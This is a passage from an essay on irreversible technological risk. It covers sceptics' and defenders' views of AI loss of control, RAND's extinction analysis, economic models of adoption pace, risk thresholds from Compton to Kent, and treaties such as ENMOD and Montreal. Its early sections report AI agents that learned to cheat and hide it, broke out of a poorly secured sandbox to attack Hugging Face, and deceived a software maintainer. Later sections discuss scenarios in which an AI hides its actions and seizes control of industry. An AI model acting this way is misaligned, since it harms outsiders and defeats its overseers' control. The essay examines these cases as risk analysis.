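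Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged present systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, avoiding oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The safety report predates that summer's incidents, which suggest progress on some of these abilities but far from all of them.

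### The sceptics' case

In 2026 Ted Nordhaus and a co-author took a sceptical view in the Breakthrough Journal. They claimed no expertise in AI, but had spent much of their careers examining environmentalists' predictions of catastrophe. In their experience, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than either side expects.

They saw little evidence that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted of their own volition. Training had rewarded cheating that nobody detected, so the agents learned to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge computing budgets, put them in a poorly secured sandbox, and switched off the safeguards that its commercial products use. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. On this account, the remedies are better training and better security.

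The article also argued that all the high-profile incidents had happened in tests designed to push models to their limits. Aircraft makers similarly test prototypes in extreme conditions, and a failure on a test flight doesn't mean that airliners in service are crashing. Nordhaus and his co-author found no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and thought the subject was distracting people from the more obvious danger of human misuse.

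Some people have considered the idea of misalignment incoherent. They argue that critics call a model misaligned both when it follows an instruction to make a bioweapon and when it ignores an instruction not to hack. They also argue that people don't share a single set of interests that a model could be aligned with. For example, most people would agree that AI shouldn't kill anyone, yet armies are building autonomous weapons to kill people.

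Other sceptics doubt the timescale. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz (2026), in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that "we are very far away" from such a disaster. Between worrying about an AI and worrying about a virus that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions, he said, "it is no contest. The worry is the virus." The same article quotes Zack Korman, founder of an AI security company, who thinks many people interpret every new event to fit a story they have believed for more than a decade. James Hammitt, a risk researcher at Harvard, observed that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones.

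Much of this is persuasive. The explanation of the Hugging Face attack is probably right, but it supports part of the argument it is meant to answer. If developers accidentally reward cheating and concealment, and agents carry those habits into new situations, training has produced behaviour that nobody intended. The argument for loss of control does not depend on agents having free will. Deception learned in training could still harm people such as the maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive.

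The comparison with test flights works well for products on sale but less well for the tests themselves, because test pilots fly over empty country and these tests reached outsiders. AISI drew attention to the danger from agents inside research laboratories, where they may have special access and fewer safeguards. Making the commercial version safe wouldn't help much if an earlier version had already done damage in the laboratory.

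The complaint about misalignment is fair if alignment means serving all of humanity's interests, but stopping a harmful agent requires much less. An agent is correctable if it stops when an authorised person tells it to, even if its users disagree about nearly everything. Deciding who should have that authority is a political problem that no training method will solve.

The historical record supports Etzioni's comparison. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox that almost certainly came from a laboratory in her building. No escaped AI is known to have killed anyone. But Etzioni compares which disaster is more likely now, while the argument about loss of control is mostly about later systems and whether people could recover. The Birmingham outbreak ended after health workers quarantined and vaccinated Parker's contacts,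 measures the virus could not deliberately resist. Someone could reasonably worry more about viruses today and still think that a far more capable AI system would be harder to recover from.

Korman's point is a good reason to prefer predictions that people made before there was evidence. Some of these have been fairly accurate. Theorists had long expected that agents might deceive people as a means to an unrelated end, and AISI observed this in July. Theorists also expected agents to become harder to stop, but the incidents so far have not been a serious test of that prediction.

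The sceptics are right that the incidents are weak evidence that AI systems have lasting, hostile goals. They are less convincing when they imply that developers can easily fix the training and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI are among the most experienced testers, and all three had such failures within a few months.

### Acting through other technologies

An AI agent has no body, so it would have to act through something or someone else to harm people on a large scale. It might persuade or pay people, or break into machines they depend on. It might also use the technologies that AI is compared with, so an epidemic caused by an engineered virus could also be an AI disaster.

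Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined this possibility in their 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI system could kill every human, not whether it would try to, and they excluded lesser catastrophes.

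They concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. This would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but people are too numerous and widely scattered for it to kill everyone. They considered engineered pathogens a plausible extinction threat. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because some places would stay habitable. Deliberately heating the planet with much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle cause it, if AI could get enough of them made without being stopped.

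The RAND team thought none of this could happen by accident. An AI system would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep going after society collapsed. It would fail if it lacked any one of these. Scientists at Falmouth reasoned similarly that K-12 could not cause an epidemic unless it got past every barrier. But the barriers for K-12 were separate biological facts that stayed the same, whereas an AI system that planned well enough to get past one of RAND's barriers might well get past the others.

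The study's scenarios also assume much of what they would need to show. An AI system that can secretly direct factories around the world and maintain them without people has already taken control of a good part of the economy, and most of the disagreement is about whether AI could ever do that. The Breakthrough Journal article also pointed out an inconsistency. The study rules out nuclear extinction because there are too few warheads, but it doesn't explain why the AI in its greenhouse scenario, which takes over industry in secret, couldn't build more.

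The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that campaigns on these dangers, criticised RAND from the other side in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*. It argued that an AI system wouldn't have to kill everyone to gain control, and could then cause extinction by any method, however slowly. The group gave the example of the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about one in 8,000, and the country then surrendered.

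This is a good objection to measuring safety by how hard it would be to kill everyone, but the example is rather weak evidence about AI. The German army had already invaded and had soldiers to occupy the country. The occupation also ended within five years because Allied armies came from outside, which would be impossible if an AI system controlled the whole world. A reader who defended RAND thought the critics should at least name another strategy that an AI system could use. The Observatory had conceded that its own scenarios were speculative and that calculation could do little to prove or disprove them.

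### AI as a means of repair

Capable AI might also make other harms easier to undo, by making repairs quicker and cheaper.

In a 2025 contest organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used programs, and correctly fixed 43 of them. If such systems became cheap and reliable, they could repair some of the old, neglected computers that allowed the Conficker worm to survive for years, although someone would still need access to the machines.

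Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a model on about 2,300 molecules to predict which ones would stop bacteria from growing. In 2020 they reported that the model had identified halicin, a compound once studied for diabetes, and that halicin had cleared drug-resistant infections in mice. Antibiotic resistance is hard to reverse, but a steady supply of new drugs would make it matter less. Halicin still has to go through the long process of testing in people.

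In 2022 a team at the University of Texas used machine learning to redesign an enzyme that digests a common plastic. The new enzyme almost completely broke down the plastic from 51 used packages within a week. It works on collected plastic warmed to about 50°C, so it can't clean up an ocean, but it could make some kinds of waste affordable to deal with.

AI can't bring back the dead, and it can't restore an extinct species unless enough of its genetic material survives. Even when a harm can be repaired, politics may prevent the repair. If an AI designed a perfect countermeasure to a gene drive, every affected country would still have to agree to release it.

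Some of these benefits don't require systems that might resist correction. The models behind halicin and the enzyme scored possible molecules or mutations, and people decided what to do with the results. Neither model had tools to act with or a long-term goal that a shutdown would interrupt. Restoring a damaged ecosystem or quickly removing carbon dioxide from the air might require much more capable systems, but nobody yet knows how much of that work would need agents acting on their own.

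## What irreversibility implies for the decision to go ahead

People who wait to find out whether a technology could do permanent harm go without its benefits in the meantime. With AI, those benefits might include new antibiotics and quicker repairs to other kinds of damage. The delay is worthwhile only if people learn something from it and can still act on what they learn. Economists worked out the basic arithmetic for this decision in 1974, and people later applied it to AI.

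### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a natural area or develop it when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A government that preserves the area can still develop it later, but it can't undo development. Arrow and Fisher showed that this makes preservation more valuable, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that a planner who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages will take irreversible steps too often.

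A small example shows why. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods if it is benign, and a loss of 30 in each if it is harmful. It has an 80 percent chance of being benign, and people can learn the truth after the first period. Until then, a period of use is worth on average

$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 30 = 2.$$

If adoption is irreversible, adopting at once is worth 2 in each period, or 4 in total. People who wait get nothing in the first period. If they learn in the meantime whether the technology is benign, perhaps through laboratory research, they adopt it in the second period only if it is. Waiting is then worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, which is more than the 4 from adopting at once. Henry's planner, who looks only at averages, would value the second period at 2 and adopt at once. The option value of waiting is 6, the difference between 8 and 2.

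But sometimes people can learn the truth only by using the technology. In that case, those who wait know no more in the second period than in the first, so waiting is worth 2, and adopting at once is better even though it is irreversible.

If adoption is reversible, people can use the technology in the first period and continue only if it turns out to be benign. This is worth $2 + 8 = 10$, regardless of how they find out.

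| Choice | Waiting reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 + 8 = 8 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Adopt, irreversibly | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Adopt, reversibly | 2 + 8 = 10 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

Going ahead can be the better choice even when it is irreversible and waiting would reveal whether the technology is harmful. If the chance of harm were 10 percent instead of 20, adopting irreversibly would be worth 12 and waiting only 9. The two are equal when the chance of harm is one in seven.

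### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists who disagree about how fast to adopt AI often disagree about how people will learn of its harms. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), assumed that people learn by waiting. In their model, a new technology speeds up growth but may turn out to be dangerous, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to switch back. The best policy is to adopt it slowly at first, then faster if no disaster occurs. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too quickly, and a uniform tax doesn't fully correct this because some industries are riskier than others.

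Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replaced this assumption with learning by use. In his model, society can adopt a fraction $x$ of the technology in the first period. If the technology is harmful, $x$ is also the chance that people notice. Applied to the example with irreversible adoption, this gives a total value of

$$2x + 8 - 6\left[x^2 + (1-x)\right] = 2 + 8x - 6x^2.$$

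The 8 is the second-period gain if the technology is benign. The bracket covers the harmful case, in which people either notice the harm and remain stuck with the fraction they have adopted, or don't notice it and adopt the rest. The best choice is to adopt two-thirds, which is worth about 4.67, compared with 4 for adopting everything at once. If people learned nothing from use, they would adopt everything, so learning makes these optimists more cautious.

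The chance to learn from use makes moderate pessimists more willing to try a technology. If the chance of harm were 26 percent, a period of use would lose 0.4 on average, and people who expected to learn nothing would leave the technology alone. People who could learn from use would do best to adopt about 47 percent of it, for an expected gain of about 1.4 overall. Reversibility strengthens the case for trying. In the example, reversible adoption is worthwhile up to a 40 percent chance of harm, even though a period of use brings an average loss above 25 percent.

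Gans thought laboratory tests worked well for drugs and physical products, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. He expected them to miss harms that depend on how people respond, as when a new social media algorithm gradually changes its users' behaviour. This is a good argument for releasing a tutoring program. But he was mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and thought that fears of catastrophe were mostly about future, more general AI. He also assumed in his model that wider use makes harm easier to notice in time. If a society is slowly forgetting how to manage without AI, wider use may make the problem worse before anyone notices.

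In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allowed for both kinds of learning and assumed that nobody can scale the technology back. In their model, the company in charge gains more from success than society does, or suffers less from failure. A company that bore a third of the harm in the example would lose 10 a period instead of 30, and would adopt everything at once. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the company wants or how much it has learned.

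Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible guarantee in the worst case. The limit caps how far the company may have scaled up by each date, and the regulator revises it as evidence comes in. In the example with learning by use, the regulator would allow two-thirds adoption in the first period and lift the cap if no harm appeared. A company might go slower than the cap to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives, but in the model this never leaves society worse off. The regulator would still need a reasonable idea of how likely harm was, and enough power to enforce the cap. The model leaves out rival companies and countries.

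A different economist, Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examined whether a regulator can limit both danger and delay. The regulator wants to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, below a ceiling. But a rival country will catch up if development takes too long. Safety research reduces the risk, though nobody knows how quickly. If the final system's monthly risk would be $h$ without safety work, the ceiling is $c$, and safety research can reduce the logarithm of the risk by at most $k$ a month, development must take at least

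$$T \ge \frac{\ln(h/c)}{k}$$

months. In Gan's main scenario $h$ is about 57 times $c$ and $k$ is about 0.236, so development takes at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30. If safety research were only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan also proposed a policy that would meet both if safety research were at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The company would use all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follow its original schedule a year late. At that minimum productivity, the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Customers would lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI over five years.

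These numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. He also assumes that the company obeys the rule and that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best human experts. The more robust result is that time is only useful if people can use it to make AI safer. A pause in which all the computing power went to serving customers would achieve much less, and the systems already in use would remain dangerous during the pause.

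### When nobody is left to learn

The value of learning by use depends on people surviving the bad outcome. Suppose that the harmful technology in the example kills everyone in the first period, a single loss of $D$. Adopting is then worth

$$0.8 \times 20 - 0.2D = 16 - 0.2D,$$

whether or not the technology has an off switch, because nobody would be left to use it. The value of 10 for reversible adoption no longer applies. If waiting reveals the truth, it is still worth 8, so it is better whenever $D$ is more than 40. If only use can reveal the truth, people have to choose between taking the gamble and never adopting the technology, and the gamble is worthwhile only if $D$ is less than 80.

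Most people would put $D$ far higher than that. If extinction is $K$ times as bad as the whole benefit is good, adopting is worthwhile only if the chance of extinction is below

$$\frac{1}{1+K}.$$

If $K$ is a million, the limit is about one in a million. The right value of $K$ is partly an ethical question, because it depends on whether the loss includes people who would otherwise have been born.

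Humanity's survival so far is even weaker evidence about the risk of extinction than a clean sandbox test is about the risk of rare behaviour, because people can examine the record only if humanity has survived.

People can still learn from smaller failures, as they did from the AI break-ins of 2026, so Gans's argument still applies to systems too weak to kill everyone. But it is hard to tell when a system has become powerful enough to do so.

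### The precautionary principle

Governments have tried to turn concern about irreversible harm into a general rule, the precautionary principle. Few people object to its weak form, such as the Rio Declaration's rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The strong form, which environmentalists and scientists proposed in the 1998 Wingspread Statement, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The open letter of March 2023 proposed a similar test for AI developers, calling for safety rules that would make their systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

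Sunstein objected that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids everything, including caution. Regulation and delay have risks too, and some of their harms, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a drug, are irreversible. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Germany closed nuclear power stations as a precaution and burned more coal. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

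This objection shows that waiting is not automatically the safe choice, but not that the risks of waiting are as great as the risks of going ahead. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would lose 600,000 lives. But about eight billion people are alive, so a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about one in 13,000. Even if AI could prevent every death, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. This crude calculation ignores future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for delay.

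The calculation assumes that the delay makes people safer. If researchers learned little, or if a more reckless country took the lead, people would lose the benefits without gaining any safety. Two people can therefore agree about the value of a life and still disagree about whether to delay, because they disagree about how the time would be used.

### How bad things are without the technology

In 2014 Baum compared solar geoengineering with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is capable across a wide range of tasks. He started with the example of Russian roulette. Few people would play for a million dollars, but a penniless person with a fatal disease that the money could cure might reasonably consider it. Whether a society should take a comparable gamble depends on the risk, the prize and how bad things would be otherwise.

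Without geoengineering, people would face unmasked global warming. Baum noted that, at its worst, heat and humidity across much of the world's land would sometimes be too high for people to cool themselves by sweating, and anyone without air conditioning would die. The risk with geoengineering is that a war or pandemic might stop the flights and cause termination shock. Baum cited estimates of 0.1 to 1 percent for the yearly chance of nuclear war and considered such a war virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. Over five centuries, the higher estimate does give a 99 percent chance, but the lower one gives only 39 percent. He thought civilisation might well survive the worst of ordinary warming but collapse after a sudden stop. If so, he argued, people might do best to accept the warming, though he didn't think anyone knew enough to decide yet.

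AGI could be a similar gamble, with a larger possible benefit. Baum imagined a system with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, in a world where humanity had a 60 percent chance of dying out from other causes. If the system succeeded, it would remove those dangers, so launching it looks like the better choice.

The comparison leaves out time, however. Suppose the 60 percent risk is spread evenly over two centuries. People who wait ten years then face about a 4.5 percent chance of dying out in the meantime. If they use the decade to reduce the risk from AGI from 50 percent to 40, their overall chance of survival is

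$$0.955 \times 0.6 \approx 57\%,$$

compared with 50 percent if they launch it at once. They should hurry only if the other dangers are close or if waiting would teach them little.

Few people who study these risks think humanity's situation is that desperate. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that nuclear war and climate change each had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 and AI at 1 in 10. By those estimates, AI is the largest single danger, so the hope that it would protect us from the others is a weak reason to rush its development.

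Baum concluded that reducing poverty, emissions and the risk of war makes people less desperate, and so less tempted to take the risk of launching geoengineering or AGI. He also noted that AI is harder to control than geoengineering, which has few other uses. AGI might grow out of the ordinary computers and software that much of the economy depends on, so giving up AGI could mean giving up useful technologies too.

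### Three in a million

American physicists faced a gamble of this kind during the Second World War. Some worried that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. Arthur Compton, who led part of the bomb project, later discussed this with the novelist Pearl Buck. According to her 1959 article, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculations put the chance slightly lower.

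Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. AI Impacts quotes him as saying in 1976 that ignition was "simply impossible". When the physicist Adrian Kent asked about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, agreed that nobody could derive the number from the physicists' report. But Compton lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and is not known to have corrected it, so Kent inferred that he probably did give the figure.

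The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate of the risk but interesting as a limit on acceptable risk. In 1945 a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton seems to have thought an atomic bomb was worth that risk, although he also told Buck that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind. Germany had surrendered before the first test in July 1945, so by Baum's reasoning the case for taking the risk was weaker than when the project began.

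### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to open the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which would smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical particle containing many strange quarks, which ordinary matter lacks. A stable strangelet with a negative charge might attract and absorb atomic nuclei until it had consumed the planet.

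At the request of the laboratory's director, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues assessed the danger in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued mainly from theory that strangelets of the right size would probably be unstable, that a stable one would almost certainly have a positive charge, which would make it harmless, and that the collisions were far too hot to form one.

They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. The Moon's survival implied that the chance of disaster over the collider's ten-year life was at most 2 in 100 billion, 2 in a million or 1 in 100,000, depending on which natural collisions they used for comparison. When they counted only collisions involving gold nuclei at the collider's full energy and made the worst assumptions about how strangelets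 would form, the Moon's survival set no limit.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, based their estimate on exploding stars instead. If cosmic rays colliding in space produced dangerous strangelets, some would end up in new stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more explosions than they do. They calculated that the chance of disaster was at most one in ten billion billion per collision, or about 2 in 100 million over ten years. They called this bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that the collider could safely run for 500 million years.

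Kent pointed out that the last claim was wrong. A risk as high as the bound would make a disaster more likely than not over 500 million years. He also multiplied the ten-year bound by the world's population of six billion, which gave 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone was not reassuring. In their first version, Jaffe and his colleagues had said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable.

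The bounds are upper limits on the risk, which may well have been zero. The collider ran for about 25 years without a catastrophe, but a machine with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would very probably have had the same record. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) examined loopholes in the bounds. For example, a strangelet might last long enough to start growing inside the laboratory but decay in space before it could reach a star. Kent noted that the loopholes did not affect the theoretical arguments.

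Kent then proposed his own limit. British rules on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing a risk until it was below one in a million a year, even if it threatened only about five people. Applying the same standard to six billion people gives a limit of about one in a million billion a year. If future generations count too, Kent's limit is ten million times stricter.

Kent considered the objections that his calculation left out the benefits of research and that a rule this strict might stop many activities besides physics. He also considered the objection that people live with much larger natural risks, such as a chance of about one in 100 million a year that an asteroid ten kilometres across will hit the Earth. He thought some of these points had merit but that nobody had shown the rule to be unworkable.

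There is a further difficulty with so strict a limit, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, identified in arguments for very small risks. A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ is the event that the argument is sound, the full probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

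Suppose a calculation puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion billion, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake. If the risk would be one in a million with such a mistake, the total risk is about one in a billion, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. Such mistakes happen. In 1954, American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million tons because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and the fallout harmed islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

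A single argument, however good, could therefore almost never show that an experiment meets Kent's limit. Several independent arguments are more convincing, because the experiment could be dangerous only if all of them were wrong. The collider's defenders had reasonably independent arguments from theory, so the decision to run it was easier to justify than some of the reassurances they gave.

### Expert probabilities for AI

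Published probabilities for an AI catastrophe are thousands of times higher than any limit the physicists discussed. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. Gan cites a 2022 estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent estimate applies to an 18-month period of very rapid progress at full speed.

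Other forecasters give much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) put it at 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

| Hazard | Probability | What the figure is |
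|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition | 3 in a million | Compton's reported limit |
| Brookhaven collider, ten years | 2 in 100 million | Upper bound from Dar and colleagues |
| Any global catastrophe, per year | 1 in a million billion | Kent's proposed limit |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Median superforecaster's judgement, 2022 |
| Extinction or similar loss of power from AI | 5 to 10% | Median AI researcher's judgement, 2023 |
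| Loss of control during rapid AI progress | 75% | AI Futures Project's judgement, 2026 |

The AI figures are judgements because researchers have nothing like the physics Bethe could rely on. No accepted theory predicts an AI system's goals from its training. Researchers also have no evidence like the Moon's survival through billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions. They can't count how often advanced AI has escaped human control, because nobody has yet built systems as capable as the ones in question.

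Some estimates look more like calculations than they are. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability:

$$0.65 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 5\%.$$

The multiplication is correct, but each number is an opinion. Changing two of the steps from 40 to 60 percent would give 12 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 percent. The scientists at Falmouth also multiplied the chances of separate steps, but they had experimental evidence for some of them.

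People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a percentage, they gave a chance of a few percent. When it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events, such as lightning deaths, the typical answer fell below one in a million. Experts who have thought about the question for years are probably less easily swayed, but a survey answer of 5 percent may sometimes mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

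Rough probabilities are still usable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the AI debate with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, which went ahead although engineers had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. Like people estimating AI risk, the engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Because doing nothing is also a choice, people have to decide using whatever evidence they have.

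A sceptic might object that if even a tiny chance of extinction counts, anyone can block a project by inventing a frightening enough story, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny, and also recommends considering who is raising the alarm. This is a fair answer if those estimates are at least somewhat informative. They would have to be far too high for AI to be acceptable by Compton's standard, since even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent is more than 1,000 times his limit.

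Some people would accept a higher limit because they expect more from AI than anyone expected from a collider. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit might be as high as 2 percent if AI would answer humanity's greatest questions. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to 160 million expected deaths. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk from each leading company at, for example, 1 percent a month. If three companies each reached that cap every month, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be about 30 percent.

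Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. Brookhaven's director had chosen the physicists who reviewed his own collider. The AI Futures Project would have third parties assess each company, but they could not measure the risk directly and would have to rely on judgement to decide whether a company had exceeded its limit.

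## What moratoria, bans and treaties have achieved

A limit on acceptable risk works only if the people who could exceed it hold back. Biologists did so in 1974, when few of them stood to lose money by waiting. Later attempts at restraint range from a treaty that every country joined to an open letter that some signatories ignored.

Suppose a company or a country would gain $G$ by ignoring a restriction. Others would notice with probability $q$ and impose a penalty $F$, and the violator would itself suffer an expected harm $h$. It has a reason to carry on if

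$$G > qF + h.$$

If a company stands to gain $20 million and has nothing to fear from the hazard itself, a $100 million fine will deter it only if the chance of detection is above 20 percent. Conscience and reputation also deter companies, but less reliably when a lot of money is at stake. A restriction can also look successful only because nobody wanted to do what it forbids.

### The ban on weather warfare

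In March 1967 American aircraft began seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the route through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. The Air Force hoped to lengthen the rainy season and turn the roads to mud. It flew about 2,600 missions before the operation ended in July 1972, soon after the New York Times exposed it. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought rainfall had risen by up to 30 percent in places, but the military had no reliable way to tell.

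The embarrassment led to the Environmental Modification Convention of 1977, known as ENMOD. Its members promise not to use environmental modification as a weapon against one another if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators agreed that "widespread" meant several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting" meant months or roughly a season, and "severe" meant serious or significant disruption or harm. Any one of these is enough, so a country could break the treaty by causing harm that everyone had recovered from a year later. An addition to the Geneva Conventions from the same year is much harder to break, because the harm must be widespread, long-term and severe all at once, and its negotiators took "long-term" to mean decades.

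No member of the treaty has ever formally accused another of violating it. This is weak evidence that the treaty works, because rainmaking was a poor weapon and $G$ was therefore close to zero. Nearly 80 states have joined, including the United States, Russia and China, but France has not. Complaints go to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The treaty also permits peaceful uses, so it would not stop a government from releasing particles to cool the climate.

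### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, by the late 1990s. Later amendments turned this into a near-total ban, from 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Unlike ENMOD, the protocol ended something companies were doing on a large scale and wanted to continue.

Substitutes made the ban on CFCs affordable. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had resisted regulation for years. In 1986 it said it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

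Governments also had good reasons to act even if others did not. Cass Sunstein pointed out in 2007 that, by the US government's figures, the United States could expect benefits of about $1.4 trillion from cutting CFCs on its own, mostly from fewer skin cancers, at a cost of $21 billion. If every country joined in, the benefits rose to about $3.6 trillion. In the inequality, $h$ was so large that the United States hardly needed a penalty to make it comply.

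The negotiators added rewards and penalties to draw in countries with less to gain. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply and a fund to help them pay for new equipment. Members could not buy CFCs from countries that stayed outside. Because the gases mix throughout the atmosphere, scientists could detect cheating from air samples, as they did with the illegal CFC-11 from eastern China.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before the science was settled. Research aircraft were collecting the decisive evidence about the Antarctic ozone hole during the final negotiations. The parties could tighten the rules as evidence came in and correct mistakes. Many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase down HFCs too. In 2025 the ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according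 to American government scientists, though its size varies considerably from year to year with the weather.

### Geoengineering bans and start-ups

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty that the United States has never joined, invited governments to prevent any climate-related geoengineering that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. They made an exception for small studies in controlled settings. The members repeated the invitation in 2016 and 2024. It isn't binding, though campaigners call it a moratorium.

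Nobody has tried to cool the planet since the 2010 decision, but mainly because nobody was about to. The decision was tested in July 2012, when a company dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada. The company hoped the iron would feed plankton, which would absorb carbon dioxide and feed salmon. Canada had agreed to the decision, but most people learned of the dumping from a newspaper three months later.

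Informal pressure has been more effective, but it has mainly stopped people who asked for permission. Researchers at Harvard University planned to release a few kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon in the stratosphere to study how it behaved there. In 2021 objections from Sámi representatives and environmental groups stopped a test flight in Sweden that would have released nothing, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. Meanwhile the American start-up Make Sunsets went ahead and launched sulphur dioxide balloons, the first of them from Mexico, and sold "cooling credits" to fund them. Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments.

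Tennessee banned geoengineering and weather modification in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Violators in Florida can face up to five years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and public airports there must report aircraft equipped for either activity. Many supporters of these laws believe, without good evidence, that aircraft are already secretly spraying chemicals.

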